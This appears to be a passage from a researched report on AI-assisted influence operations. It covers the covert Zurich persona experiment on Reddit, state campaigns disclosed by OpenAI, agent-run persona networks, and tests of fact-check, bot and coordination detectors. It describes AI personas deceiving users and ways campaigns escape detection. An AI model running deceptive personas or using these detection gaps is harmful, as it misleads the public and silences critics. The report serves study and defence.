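Researchers at the University of Zurich tried personas on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, the forum from which Olejnik took discussions. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, according to the programmer Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments.

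Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) described personas including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised for breaking this rule but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. They also said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

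Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators complained that the bots had posed as survivors of sexual assault, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving the forum's members. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the moderators also objected that the researchers had collected information about users to tailor messages to them, had adopted this method without a new ethical review, and had contacted the moderators only after finishing.

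The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Olejnik, summarising a draft, reports that AI comments could persuade better than human ones, especially when the researchers personalised them. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that personal details added little, and the difference is hard to explain without a published study.

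The experiment is better evidence about whether personas can avoid detection than about whether they can persuade people. Dozens of personas took part in a well-moderated forum for four months, and the moderators apparently found out only because the researchers told them. But the network posted only about a dozen comments a day, and people read each one before it was posted. Thousands of posts a day would have been much easier to notice.

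Its discovery may also have harmed discussion. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. If she is right to worry, just knowing that a persona network exists could discourage people from talking.

### Persuading one person and silencing a crowd

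Hackenburg and colleagues paid volunteers who each talked privately with a single model. They call this an important limit on their results, because it is unclear how many people would keep up a demanding political conversation with an AI outside a survey. The users of r/ChangeMyView were unusually willing too, because they had asked for arguments against their own views, which people posting under #KeepStAnnes have not done.

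An operator who wants to keep a square empty may not need to persuade anyone. Suppose a persona's rebuttal lowers one resident's support for the hospital from 85 out of 100 to 75. She still supports it and may well come on Saturday. Her neighbour's support stays at 85, but he stays at home because he never sees the notice among the posts about cherry trees. A persuasion experiment would show an effect only from the rebuttal, because it measures changes in opinion rather than attendance.

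Persuasion by conversation also has to reach people one at a time, while a flood of posts hinders everyone who opens the page. Arguing in public risks keeping everyone talking about the hospital.

Argument could still suppress discussion in ways that an opinion survey would miss. A persona can keep replying indefinitely, so it could keep the nurse answering objections all Friday evening when she had meant to phone her neighbours. Readers might also find an endless quarrel unpleasant and leave. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, so their results can't show how often either would happen.

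None of these experiments compares distraction with rebuttal. A direct test would need real people who agree to use an experimental platform for a week or two, without knowing in advance which posts are fake. Researchers could announce an event and randomly divide the participants into three groups. One group would see added posts that change the subject, another the same number of posts arguing against the event, and the third no added posts. The researchers would count how many people in each group saw the announcement, kept discussing it and came to the event. Because the first two groups would see the same number of added posts, any difference between them would have to come from what the posts said.

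### The swarm forecast and the need for local people

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to combine the abilities that these experiments test separately. A swarm could also improve itself, by trying out millions of small variations in its messages and spreading the ones that worked faster than a human team could. Much of the forecast concerns persuasion, especially the false impression that many independent people agree. But the paper also describes several ways in which a swarm could suppress discussion:

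- Thousands of personas could direct abuse at a journalist or dissident, adapting it to the target's responses, until the target withdrew from public life.
- Cheap spam could fill people's feeds and make human conversation harder to find.
- People who suspected that much of what they read came from software could retreat into private groups or stop posting.
- Platforms could respond to the spam by favouring accounts with many followers or a verification badge, which would push ordinary users out of sight.

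The last of these would be especially bad for someone like the nurse. She has few followers, so a platform's defence against the flood could hide her notice as effectively as the flood itself.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms and governments behave. For example, platforms earn money from engagement, so they would have a reason to act before too many users left. They also discuss the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election. One percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But if the campaign failed because posts from strangers rarely change how people vote, an AI swarm that wrote more of them would fail for the same reason.

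*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* is more cautious about what AI can do alone. It argues that effective campaigns still depend on networks of people with local roots, so campaigns that combine people and AI are more likely than fully autonomous ones. Models would produce, vary and translate messages in volume, while people would supply political judgement, knowledge of the local language and culture, access to established accounts, and the credibility of being known locally. In many African languages, models still make mistakes that could expose a persona, although moderation software struggles with the same languages. Schroeder is the lead author of this paper too, so it refines the original forecast more than it challenges it.

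How much local help a network needs probably depends on its purpose. To rebut the nurse convincingly, a persona would have to know about the inspections, the bus routes to the new hospital and whom people in the town respect, but to post about cherry trees it would need little more than the name of the canal. Distraction may therefore be easier to automate fully, if the operator can get enough accounts.

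## Disclosed operations: how states have used language models so far

Distraction may be the easiest tactic to automate, but the operations that AI companies and journalists have exposed so far mostly insulted dissidents, criticised foreign governments and promoted the operators' own websites. Clear evidence of distraction comes only from a Chinese police operation, which also used many other tactics. These cases may underrepresent distraction, however, because most of the posts that investigators found addressed people outside the operator's own country, and because an AI company is more likely to notice a request for insults than a request for posts about an innocuous subject such as cherry trees.

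### One user's status reports

The most detailed case comes from February 2026, when OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had mostly asked the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. One status report put the number of people working on these campaigns in the user's province at 300, and others mentioned similar teams in other provinces. The teams used thousands of accounts on Weibo, WeChat and more than 300 foreign platforms. The user also claimed that the teams had experimented with Chinese language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers.

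Like the Zhanggong emails, these are internal documents that staff wrote at least partly for their superiors. But they describe posts instead of reproducing them, so nobody can sort a random sample of them into categories as King and colleagues did. OpenAI had to search the internet for matching activity, and found some, but none of it appeared to come from ChatGPT.

At different times the user mentioned more than 100 tactics. One was to flood conversations critical of the Party with favourable "or irrelevant content". Others included spreading false stories about dissidents, stirring up quarrels among them, hacking their livestreams and harassing their families. OpenAI doesn't say how many posts each tactic produced. Flooding takes far more posts than forging a document, so it could account for most of the operation's output.

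### Getting a platform to silence a critic

Some of the tactics were meant to make a platform restrict a critic's account. The user described how operators had done this to Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X:

1. Fake accounts posted abuse in reply to his tweets.
2. He argued back.
3. The operators filed thousands of complaints that his replies broke X's rules.
4. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the fakes.

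When OpenAI checked in late November 2025, X had placed a warning screen over Hui Bo's account, and several accounts with his name and picture appeared in search results. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the complaints or that they had led to the restriction.

False complaints let a government use a foreign platform's power over its users. In the first step, the operators abused Hui Bo both to upset him and to make him argue, because an angry reply gave them something to report. An operator who worries that argument keeps a discussion alive might still start one if it could get the critic's account removed.

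The police tried other ways of reaching critics abroad. According to the user, operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that public statements had broken the law. Others forged US county court documents to get a platform to remove an account, but did not complete the attempt. They also set up fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents before the dissidents themselves could start using the platform. OpenAI found five that impersonated Hui Bo, all created on the same day in December 2024.

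The lookalike accounts could reduce how many people saw a critic's posts, and the harassment could reduce how much the critic took part. According to the status reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI takes these claims seriously, partly because the harassment extended offline, but it found that Hui Bo and two other targets were still active at the end of November 2025. The people who wrote the reports also had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

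### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

One campaign can be followed from plan to result. In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister, after she had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan had six elements:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her;
- criticising her position on immigration, partly through emails to Japanese politicians from supposed foreign residents;
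- using fake accounts and local internet users to complain about the cost of living;
- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- stirring up anger about US tariffs, to draw attention from Japan's relations with China to its relations with America;
- spreading positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

The tariff element was distraction in the strict sense. The last element was the only rebuttal, because it alone addressed what Takaichi had said.

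ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The report covered the first five elements but didn't mention Inner Mongolia. The operators seem to have either dropped the rebuttal or had nothing to report about it. The tariff posts did appear. The operators used them to try to replace one source of anger with another, for example by complaining about the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming, whereas Zhanggong's slogans were cheerful.

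All five remaining elements led away from Inner Mongolia, so a broad definition of distraction could cover the whole campaign, but that would make the term much less useful. Unlike a post about beef prices, a post accusing Takaichi of extremism keeps her at the centre of the discussion and makes a claim that a fact-checker can examine, as the attack on the nurse did in the St Anne's example.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign. OpenAI traced one of its hashtags, which means "right-wing symbiont", to X, YouTube, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv. By 28 November none of the YouTube videos had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and most of the tweets had no likes, replies or shares. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI probably missed some posts that had done better.

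The operators' own figures also show little engagement with their wider work abroad. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 percent) had received more than 300 shares or comments. This low figure is fairly credible because the unit had an incentive to present its work favourably.

### Contractors and a "water army"

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese cases. The operators of the first probably worked for a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and posted comments and cartoons claiming that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They linked to real news articles about power prices and used hashtags such as #datacenters. GoLaxy, the company in the leaked documents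 that Axios reported on, appears to be another private Chinese firm in this business.

Americans were already arguing about data centres and electricity prices, and the operators joined in on one side. A campaign like this depends on the discussion continuing. A propaganda office responding to a riot would also use fake accounts, but for almost the opposite purpose, to suppress discussion.

The same operators also tried to harass Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, whom the police operation had also targeted. They asked ChatGPT for short insults aimed at his team's X account, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. They also invented Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage another critic, a former Chinese police officer living there, to criticise America instead. The officer had a real audience and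 was already criticising the US, and the operators wanted more of that criticism.

One of their work reports, on how to run Facebook accounts, recommended building trustworthy personas with everyday lives, posting about lifestyle and current affairs, and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook removed the first ones. As with the Russian trolls' blogs, the harmless posts were meant to make the personas look real, not to distract anyone.

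In the second case, the operators' vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system, though OpenAI could not identify their employer. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a platform. They asked for short, colloquial comments in bulk, mainly attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They also asked for cartoons and specified that these could show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. They also harassed dissidents and spread antisemitic claims. A connected group of accounts on X falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been stolen.

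OpenAI found that most of the posts in both campaigns attracted little or no response. It is not a neutral observer, because it was one of the targets and the AI industry depends on data centres, so its suggestions about what Beijing intended call for caution. Its finding about the response is more believable, because a company that wanted to exaggerate the threat would have preferred to report that the posts were widely noticed.

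### Russian operations: the importance of an audience

Russian operators have mostly used ChatGPT to produce and promote propaganda for foreign audiences. In February 2026, OpenAI described a group connected to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The group's posts praised Russia and its allies, criticised Ukraine and accused Western countries of interfering in other countries. Some appeared on Rybar's channels, and others on accounts with no declared connection to it.

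One prompt in this case produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, which created something close to a natural experiment. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower numbers probably mattered more than AI having written the tweets.

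That is likely, although the comparison is rough. The top tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one, while its account had only about 725 times as many followers. Differences in wording, timing or resharing could account for the rest. But if even part of the gap is due to followers, a language model doesn't solve an operator's main problem, which is that a new persona has no audience. The operator must build one, buy an account that already has one, or post where other people are reading, as the Russian bots did with protest hashtags in 2011.

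OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website claimed famous academics as members and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 came from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts that linked to the site. They also replied to real users on Substack, a newsletter platform, but the replies usually asked people to follow the institute, so they resembled advertising more than argument. Most posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

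A third group, probably also working from Russia, wrote long articles about African politics for a ChatGPT-assisted campaign OpenAI called "No Bell". Websites in several African countries published pieces under the name of Manuel Godsin, an academic who does not seem to exist. Most of the pieces praised Russia or criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States, and some defended Russia's role in Africa. The articles did much better than the group's Facebook pages, the largest of which had about 3,000 followers.

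### Mass commenting from Iran

Iranian operators wrote large numbers of comments, but they too had more success with articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) includes a section on mass commenting by a network in Iran. The network generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which received relatively few views, likes or replies, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reported that the comments cast the United States as an aggressor, questioned Israel's reliability as an ally, and presented Iran as a victim standing up to pressure. Presenting Iran this way defends a disputed position, so it counts as rebuttal, even if the comments weren't replies to particular critics.

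The same network invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published nearly 100 of these pieces. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) noted that, across OpenAI's findings, false stories in established media generally reached more people than posts from fake accounts. The network appeared to be a commercial one working for a client OpenAI could not identify.

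Banning such operators doesn't necessarily stop them. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes an operation, probably linked to Iran, that returned after an earlier ban. The operation was again producing batches of short comments, this time in English and Spanish, for X accounts that posed as residents of the countries they discussed.

### Comments for hire

Private clients have commissioned campaigns that closely resemble those of states. In one that OpenAI disclosed in February 2026, operators in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested by the Argentine authorities and described in the press as an alleged cult leader. Their instructions required every fake account to post 20 times a day. The campaign is the clearest example of rebuttal among the disclosed operations. Its comments denied that Rudnev had done anything wrong, and some cited an article that appeared to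 refute a *Rolling Stone Argentina* report about him. One of the operators had edited that article the day before it was published.

The operators posted some of these comments under the magazine's posts about music, where a reader interested in the singer on the cover would have found strangers complaining about a court case. The comments changed the subject to draw attention to a controversy. A program that looked only for irrelevant comments would have flagged them, but anyone who took that as evidence that the operators were hiding something would have been wrong.

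OpenAI gave the name "High Five" to an operation probably run by a public relations firm. The operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to "inundate" the comment sections on Facebook. They posted thousands of comments there and on TikTok, none of which received more than nine replies, likes or shares. OpenAI judged the attempt at best partly successful. However, engagement is a poor measure of flooding, because a comment can push others down the page without anyone liking it. To find out whether the flooding worked, researchers would have to measure how many genuine comments readers still saw.

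### Campaigns that agents ran

In most of these operations, people ran the campaign and used a language model as an assistant. They asked it for comments, translations, code and, very often, reports to their managers. The *New York Times* investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described something closer to the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues had predicted. According to US officials and security researchers, operators in Iran, China and Israel built agents from open Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, wrote posts and coordinated their messages with little human involvement.

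The Iranian state's campaign targeted Americans. Its personas claimed to live in major US cities, spread popular memes, opposed the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers, many more than most of the ChatGPT-assisted comment campaigns had. But some of those followers may also have been fake, and real followers may not have read the posts.

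Frenkel and colleagues' sources traced two other campaigns to private companies in Israel and identified one of the companies as IntelEye, a firm in Tel Aviv. A US security official told them that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts about Israel's national elections and argued both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. An operator might argue both sides to make people angrier, to build an audience before choosing a side, or to test the software, none of which would require people to stop talking.

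The sources called the campaigns crude. Most of the information comes from anonymous officials, and the article gives little detail about what the Chinese agents posted. It is good evidence that agents can now run a persona network from beginning to end, but it doesn't show that they have silenced anyone.

### Attack and amplification, with little distraction

Grouping the operations by what their posts did shows a pattern very different from the one in Zhanggong. Here, "amplify" means promoting a message, person or organisation, and a dash means the published accounts describe no such activity.

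| Operation | Distract | Rebut | Attack | Amplify | Trigger takedowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese police against dissidents | Irrelevant posts, listed as a tactic | – | Dissidents and their families | Pro-Party content | False complaints |
| Chinese police against Takaichi | US tariffs | Planned, apparently dropped | Takaichi | Own hashtags | – |
| Chinese contractor on data centres | – | – | US data centres, Li Ying | News about electricity prices | – |
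| Chinese "water army" on tariffs | – | – | US, Israel, dissidents, OpenAI | One another's posts | – |
| Rybar-linked accounts | – | – | Ukraine, Western countries | Russia, Rybar | – |
| "No Bell" in Africa | – | Some defence of Russia | Ukraine, Britain, US | Russia | – |
| Burke Institute | – | – | Ukraine, EU, German government | A fake think tank | – |
| Iranian mass commenting | – | Iran as a victim | US, Israel | – | – |
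| Iranian agents | – | – | Republican Party | Popular memes | – |
| Israeli firm's agents | – | Possibly, in replies | Netanyahu, in some posts | Netanyahu, in others | – |
| Campaign for Rudnev | – | Denials of wrongdoing | Courts, *Rolling Stone Argentina* | Own articles | – |

All eleven operations attacked somebody, but only two used distraction, and the same Chinese police organisation seems to have been behind both. Rebuttal was a little more common, but it was the main activity only in the campaign for Rudnev, which had no known connection to a government. In Zhanggong's leaked emails, by contrast, about 80 percent of the posts were cheerleading, and almost none were arguments or taunts.

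However, the table counts operations, while the Zhanggong percentages count posts, so the police could have produced more irrelevant posts than there were attacks in all the other operations combined. Most of the operations also weren't meant to end a discussion. They were meant to make Americans argue about electricity, or to improve Africans' opinion of Russia. Only the police operation and the harassment of dissidents in the two June cases were plainly attempts at suppression. The eleven operations therefore provide only two or three examples of states using language models to silence people, all from China.

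In those cases, the operators relied on frightening or discrediting individuals and on getting platforms to restrict them. These methods differ from those used in Zhanggong, but language models probably didn't cause the difference. The fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, which the police user described as the work of "cyber special operations" teams, spread online in August 2023. Earlier that year, the US Justice Department had accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts to harass critics abroad. The police seem to have been using these methods before they added language models.

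### At home and abroad, police and propaganda offices

The obvious explanation is that Zhanggong's commenters wrote for Chinese citizens, while most of the posts OpenAI traced were aimed at foreigners or Chinese exiles. Distraction might work against a local protest, but an exile with a large following abroad will keep it even if a few hundred accounts post slogans about martyrs. The operator can't delete the exile's posts or send the police, so the remaining options are abuse, impersonation and false complaints.

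The police operation could have been a test of this, because it posted on both Chinese and foreign networks. The user described millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones. Foreign posts were therefore probably less than 5 percent of the total, but they make up nearly all of OpenAI's examples. The content of the domestic posts is unknown. They might have been as cheerful as Zhanggong's, and if so, the whole operation would resemble the 2017 findings much more than its visible part does.

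The domestic incidents in the status reports mostly involve offline intimidation. In one, police arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a tweet in favour of Taiwan. In another, plainclothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures as if local people had made them. These incidents show that the police treated posting as part of a larger effort, but not what share of the online work was distraction.

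The type of organisation might matter as much as the audience. A propaganda office has to keep public opinion calm, and its staff can earn credit by producing many safe posts. Police officers investigate particular people, so their campaigns would naturally have named targets. The data-centre case suggests that the division isn't strict, because a contractor for provincial governments also tried to insult Li Ying. But OpenAI does not identify the contractor's clients, and some of them may have been police departments.

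The two explanations are hard to separate with the available evidence. Researchers have a large set of posts by a propaganda office at home, from before capable language models existed, and descriptions of police campaigns abroad from afterwards. They have no comparable set of posts by a propaganda office abroad, by the police at home, or by any office at home that uses a language model.

For the same reason, the disclosed operations can't settle why the Chinese state avoided rebuttal in Zhanggong. If it did so because skilled labour was expensive, cheap text should have led to more argument at home, but nobody has looked for it there. Attacks abroad fit the idea that the government avoids argument at home so that it can learn from honest criticism, but a government that merely disliked its critics would attack them too. The disclosed operations show only that cheap text hasn't led to an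 obvious flood of careful rebuttals abroad. The police had a chance to answer Takaichi's criticism, but their report on the campaign included only the other five elements.

### What AI companies are likely to miss

An AI company can study only the people who use its models. OpenAI learned of the police operation because one member used ChatGPT to edit reports, and the posts it then traced apparently did not come from ChatGPT. If that person had edited the reports with DeepSeek, the operation might still be secret. The agents that Frenkel and colleagues described ran on open models, and US intelligence, platforms and outside researchers had to find them.

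An AI company will notice some of its users' requests more easily than others. If a user asks for twenty insults about a named dissident, the model may refuse and leave a record that an investigator can find, but a request for twenty cheerful comments about cherry trees looks like ordinary tourism marketing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledged a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or part of an abuse.

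The next step of an investigation has the same bias. To connect a prompt to an operation, investigators search for the generated text on social media. A rare hashtag or a strange accusation leads them to the right accounts, whereas "I love China" would turn up an enormous number of genuine posts. Victims also help by reporting threats, but people have little reason to report a stranger for praising the spring weather.

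Much of the pattern in the table could arise because companies find some kinds of operation more often than others. Suppose that ten operations mainly attack people and ten mainly distract them, and that a company finds half of the attackers but only one in ten of the distractors. It would publish five cases of attack and one of distraction. A reader would conclude that attack was five times as common, when the two were equally common. Nobody can correct the published counts for this difference, because the real detection rates are unknown.

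Some of the bias may run in the other direction. If ChatGPT refuses to insult Li Ying, an operator who wants insults has a reason to switch to an open model, where OpenAI can't see the activity, while an operator who wants pleasant comments can stay. But operators have to try a request before learning that the model will refuse it, and the attempt gives OpenAI evidence. On balance, company reports probably understate distraction.

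Companies also decide which cases to publish. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had uncovered 30 covert operations in two and a half years, or about one a month. A fake think tank or a plot against a prime minister makes a more useful warning than an office that produces patriotic slogans, which a company may not count as a threat at all. Zhanggong's commenters would have been easy to overlook for all these reasons. Their requests to a language model would have resembled those of a teacher preparing for Martyrs' Day, their posts would have matched thousands of sincere ones, and nobody would have complained. They were exposed only through a leak of the office's own emails.

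## Detector tests: finding false claims, fake accounts and coordination

Of the three main kinds of detector, only coordination detectors have much chance of catching a post like Zhanggong's "I love China". Claim-based detectors look for false statements, and this post contains none. Account-based detectors look for signs of a fake or automated account, but a real civil servant may have typed the post. Coordination detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, so they can work even when every post is harmless. They have scored almost perfectly on one network run with ChatGPT, but much less well on most state campaigns.

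### Checking claims

Claim-based detection is automated fact-checking. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets shared tasks for researchers in this field, describes a process with roughly four steps:

1. Pick out the statements that someone could check.
2. Search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim, because people keep repeating disproved claims in new words.
3. Gather further evidence from other sources.
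4. Decide how far the claim is true.

The 2026 tasks include checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing a complete fact-checking article. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) focused on the second step. Competitors had to match posts to existing fact-checks, both in the same language and in other languages.

This process would work well on the rebutting post about St Anne's, which mentions three failed inspections. The first step would filter out "I love China" and most of the posts in the Zhanggong emails. About 94 percent of those posts were cheerleading or praise without argument, so even a perfect fact-checking program would have found almost none of the operation.

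Competitions like these measure whether a program handles claims correctly, not whether it finds campaigns. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested whether a campaign can be identified from the text of its posts, whether or not the posts are true. They studied 20 campaigns that Twitter had removed between 2018 and 2021. They trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on posts from some of the campaigns and from genuine users who discussed similar topics.

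The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. BERT scored 0.88 on new accounts from the campaigns it had trained on, but 0.52 on campaigns by a government absent from its training data, where guessing would have scored about 0.5. BERT had apparently learned the topics of particular campaigns, which did little to help it detect others.

### Scoring accounts

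An account-based detector turns an account's profile and recent activity into numbers, then compares them with the numbers for accounts that people have already labelled as fake or genuine. Botometer-v4, one of the best-known detectors, uses more than 1,000 numbers covering the profile, the content and mood of the posts, the account's connections and when it posts.

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, compared it with a much simpler method of their own. They wrote each account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and dots for long pauses. They then cut the string into pieces and measured how much the account's behaviour changed from one piece to the next. People's behaviour changed moderately, while bots' behaviour tended to change either very little or a lot.

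Botometer scored 0.92 and the simpler method scored 0.86 on 32,056 bots and 42,773 human accounts. These are good scores, but the programs were trained and tested on accounts from the same collections. Nearly half of the bots came from a single collection, and fewer than 2 percent came from the two collections about elections. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well either program would detect political personas.

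*TRACE-Bot* (2026) is designed to detect accounts run by language models. It combines profile information, patterns of activity and signs of machine-written text. Among other things, it measures how much the record of an account's actions can be compressed, since a repetitive sequence compresses more than a varied one.

None of this helps much with a comment like "I love China", because three common words are too few to show whether a machine wrote them. The account may not look strange either, since many of Zhanggong's commenters posted from their own everyday accounts.

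### Linking accounts

Coordination detectors compare accounts with one another. Many of them build on a method that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues published in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021). Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, describe a version with three steps:

1. Record which accounts used which items, such as hashtags, links or reposted messages, and give rare items more weight than popular ones.
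2. Compare the records of every pair of accounts, and score their similarity from 0 to 1.
3. Remove the weaker links and examine the groups that remain.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 accounts have used #KeepStAnnes and only five have used #CanalBlossom. Under a common weighting rule, the popular hashtag has a weight of about 0.7 and the rare one about 5.3. Two accounts that have used both hashtags once have a similarity of 1. Two accounts that share only #KeepStAnnes, and have each used a different rare hashtag, have a similarity of about 0.02. The five accounts posting about blossom would therefore look coordinated, but the hundreds of residents who support the hospital would not.

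The calculation does not depend on whether a post is true, or even whether it makes a claim, so it could find a group of accounts posting "I love China" if they also shared something less common than that sentiment.

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) added timing. Each time two accounts use the same item, their link grows by *e*^(−*βt*) / (*n* − 1), where *t* is the time between the two posts, *n* is the number of accounts that used the item, and *β* sets how quickly the effect fades. If the effect halves every hour, two of the five #CanalBlossom accounts add almost 0.25 to their link by posting a minute apart, but only 0.004 by posting six hours apart. The team built separate networks for hashtags, web links, mentions and reposts, then looked for groups of accounts that were closely connected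 across all four.

The study compared 20 methods on 26 sets of accounts, each containing a known campaign and genuine users. On a measure that rewards finding large groups with few genuine users, the combined method had the best average rank, 3.1. Matching similar text averaged 12.2, and counting shared reposts came last at 15.4. Methods that relied on one kind of activity failed when a campaign didn't use it. For example, counting shared reposts found nothing in the Iranian campaigns.

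### A botnet run with ChatGPT

*Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting cryptocurrency scams. The accounts followed and amplified one another. Ariyarathne and colleagues later tested their own approach alongside three methods from Pacheco and colleagues, both on this network and on 32 state campaigns. Half of the accounts in each test were genuine, so flagging every account would have given an F1 of 0.67.

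| Method | F1 on the ChatGPT network | Average F1 on state campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reposts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Shared posting times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Similar changes in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Varied text did not protect the ChatGPT network from detection, because its accounts still reposted the same messages and were active at the same times. However, the test may have been too easy. The genuine accounts came from researchers' collections completed by 2019, several years before ChatGPT existed. If their posts also date from that period, hardly any genuine user could have reposted the same messages as a bot or been active on the same days.

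The state campaigns were harder to detect. On average, looking for shared reposts or hashtags did worse than flagging every account. The method based on changes in behaviour did much better, but it had the considerable advantage of learning from labelled members of the same campaign, which investigators facing a new campaign don't have.

Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that detectors can perform much worse on campaigns by an unfamiliar government than on familiar campaigns. The score for a detector using account features fell from 0.83 to 0.44. Scores for two published detectors that link accounts fell less, from 0.89 to 0.70 and from 0.92 to 0.79.

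A detector can also cope with unfamiliar campaigns without linking accounts. Tian and Rizoiu's own detector reads one account's history at a time and scored 0.81. They trained it on simulated accounts that began by imitating past campaigns, most of which then adapted their behaviour in contests with other detectors. It still missed 15 percent of the adaptive accounts and flagged 10 percent of genuine ones. At those rates, if 1 percent of the accounts on a real platform were fake, only about 8 percent of the accounts it flagged would be fake.

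### Large networks are easier to find

Any large discussion contains groups of people who behave alike, such as fans of the same team or residents who read the same news. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) asked when such a group is too closely synchronised to be a coincidence.

For each pair of accounts, they estimated *p*, the probability that two independent users would act so close together. They converted this to a score, −ln *p* − 1, which averages zero for unrelated pairs. One of the tests they analysed can detect a group of *k* accounts among *n* once the average score within the group exceeds √*n* / (*k* − 1). With 10,000 accounts in a discussion, that formula gives these thresholds:

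| Coordinated accounts | Average score needed | Typical *p* for a pair in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

For unrelated pairs, the typical *p*, measured as a geometric mean, is 0.37. A group of 20 therefore has to be much more synchronised than ordinary users for the test to detect it, but a group of 400 has to be only slightly more synchronised.

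This should make a large flood easier to detect than a small team of arguers. Four hundred personas posting about cherry trees will almost certainly leave some pattern, whereas twenty personas answering the nurse might go unnoticed. Language models make the small team more practical because each persona can write a competent reply to every critic. Coordination detection may therefore work better against distraction than against rebuttal, but only because distraction tends to involve more accounts.

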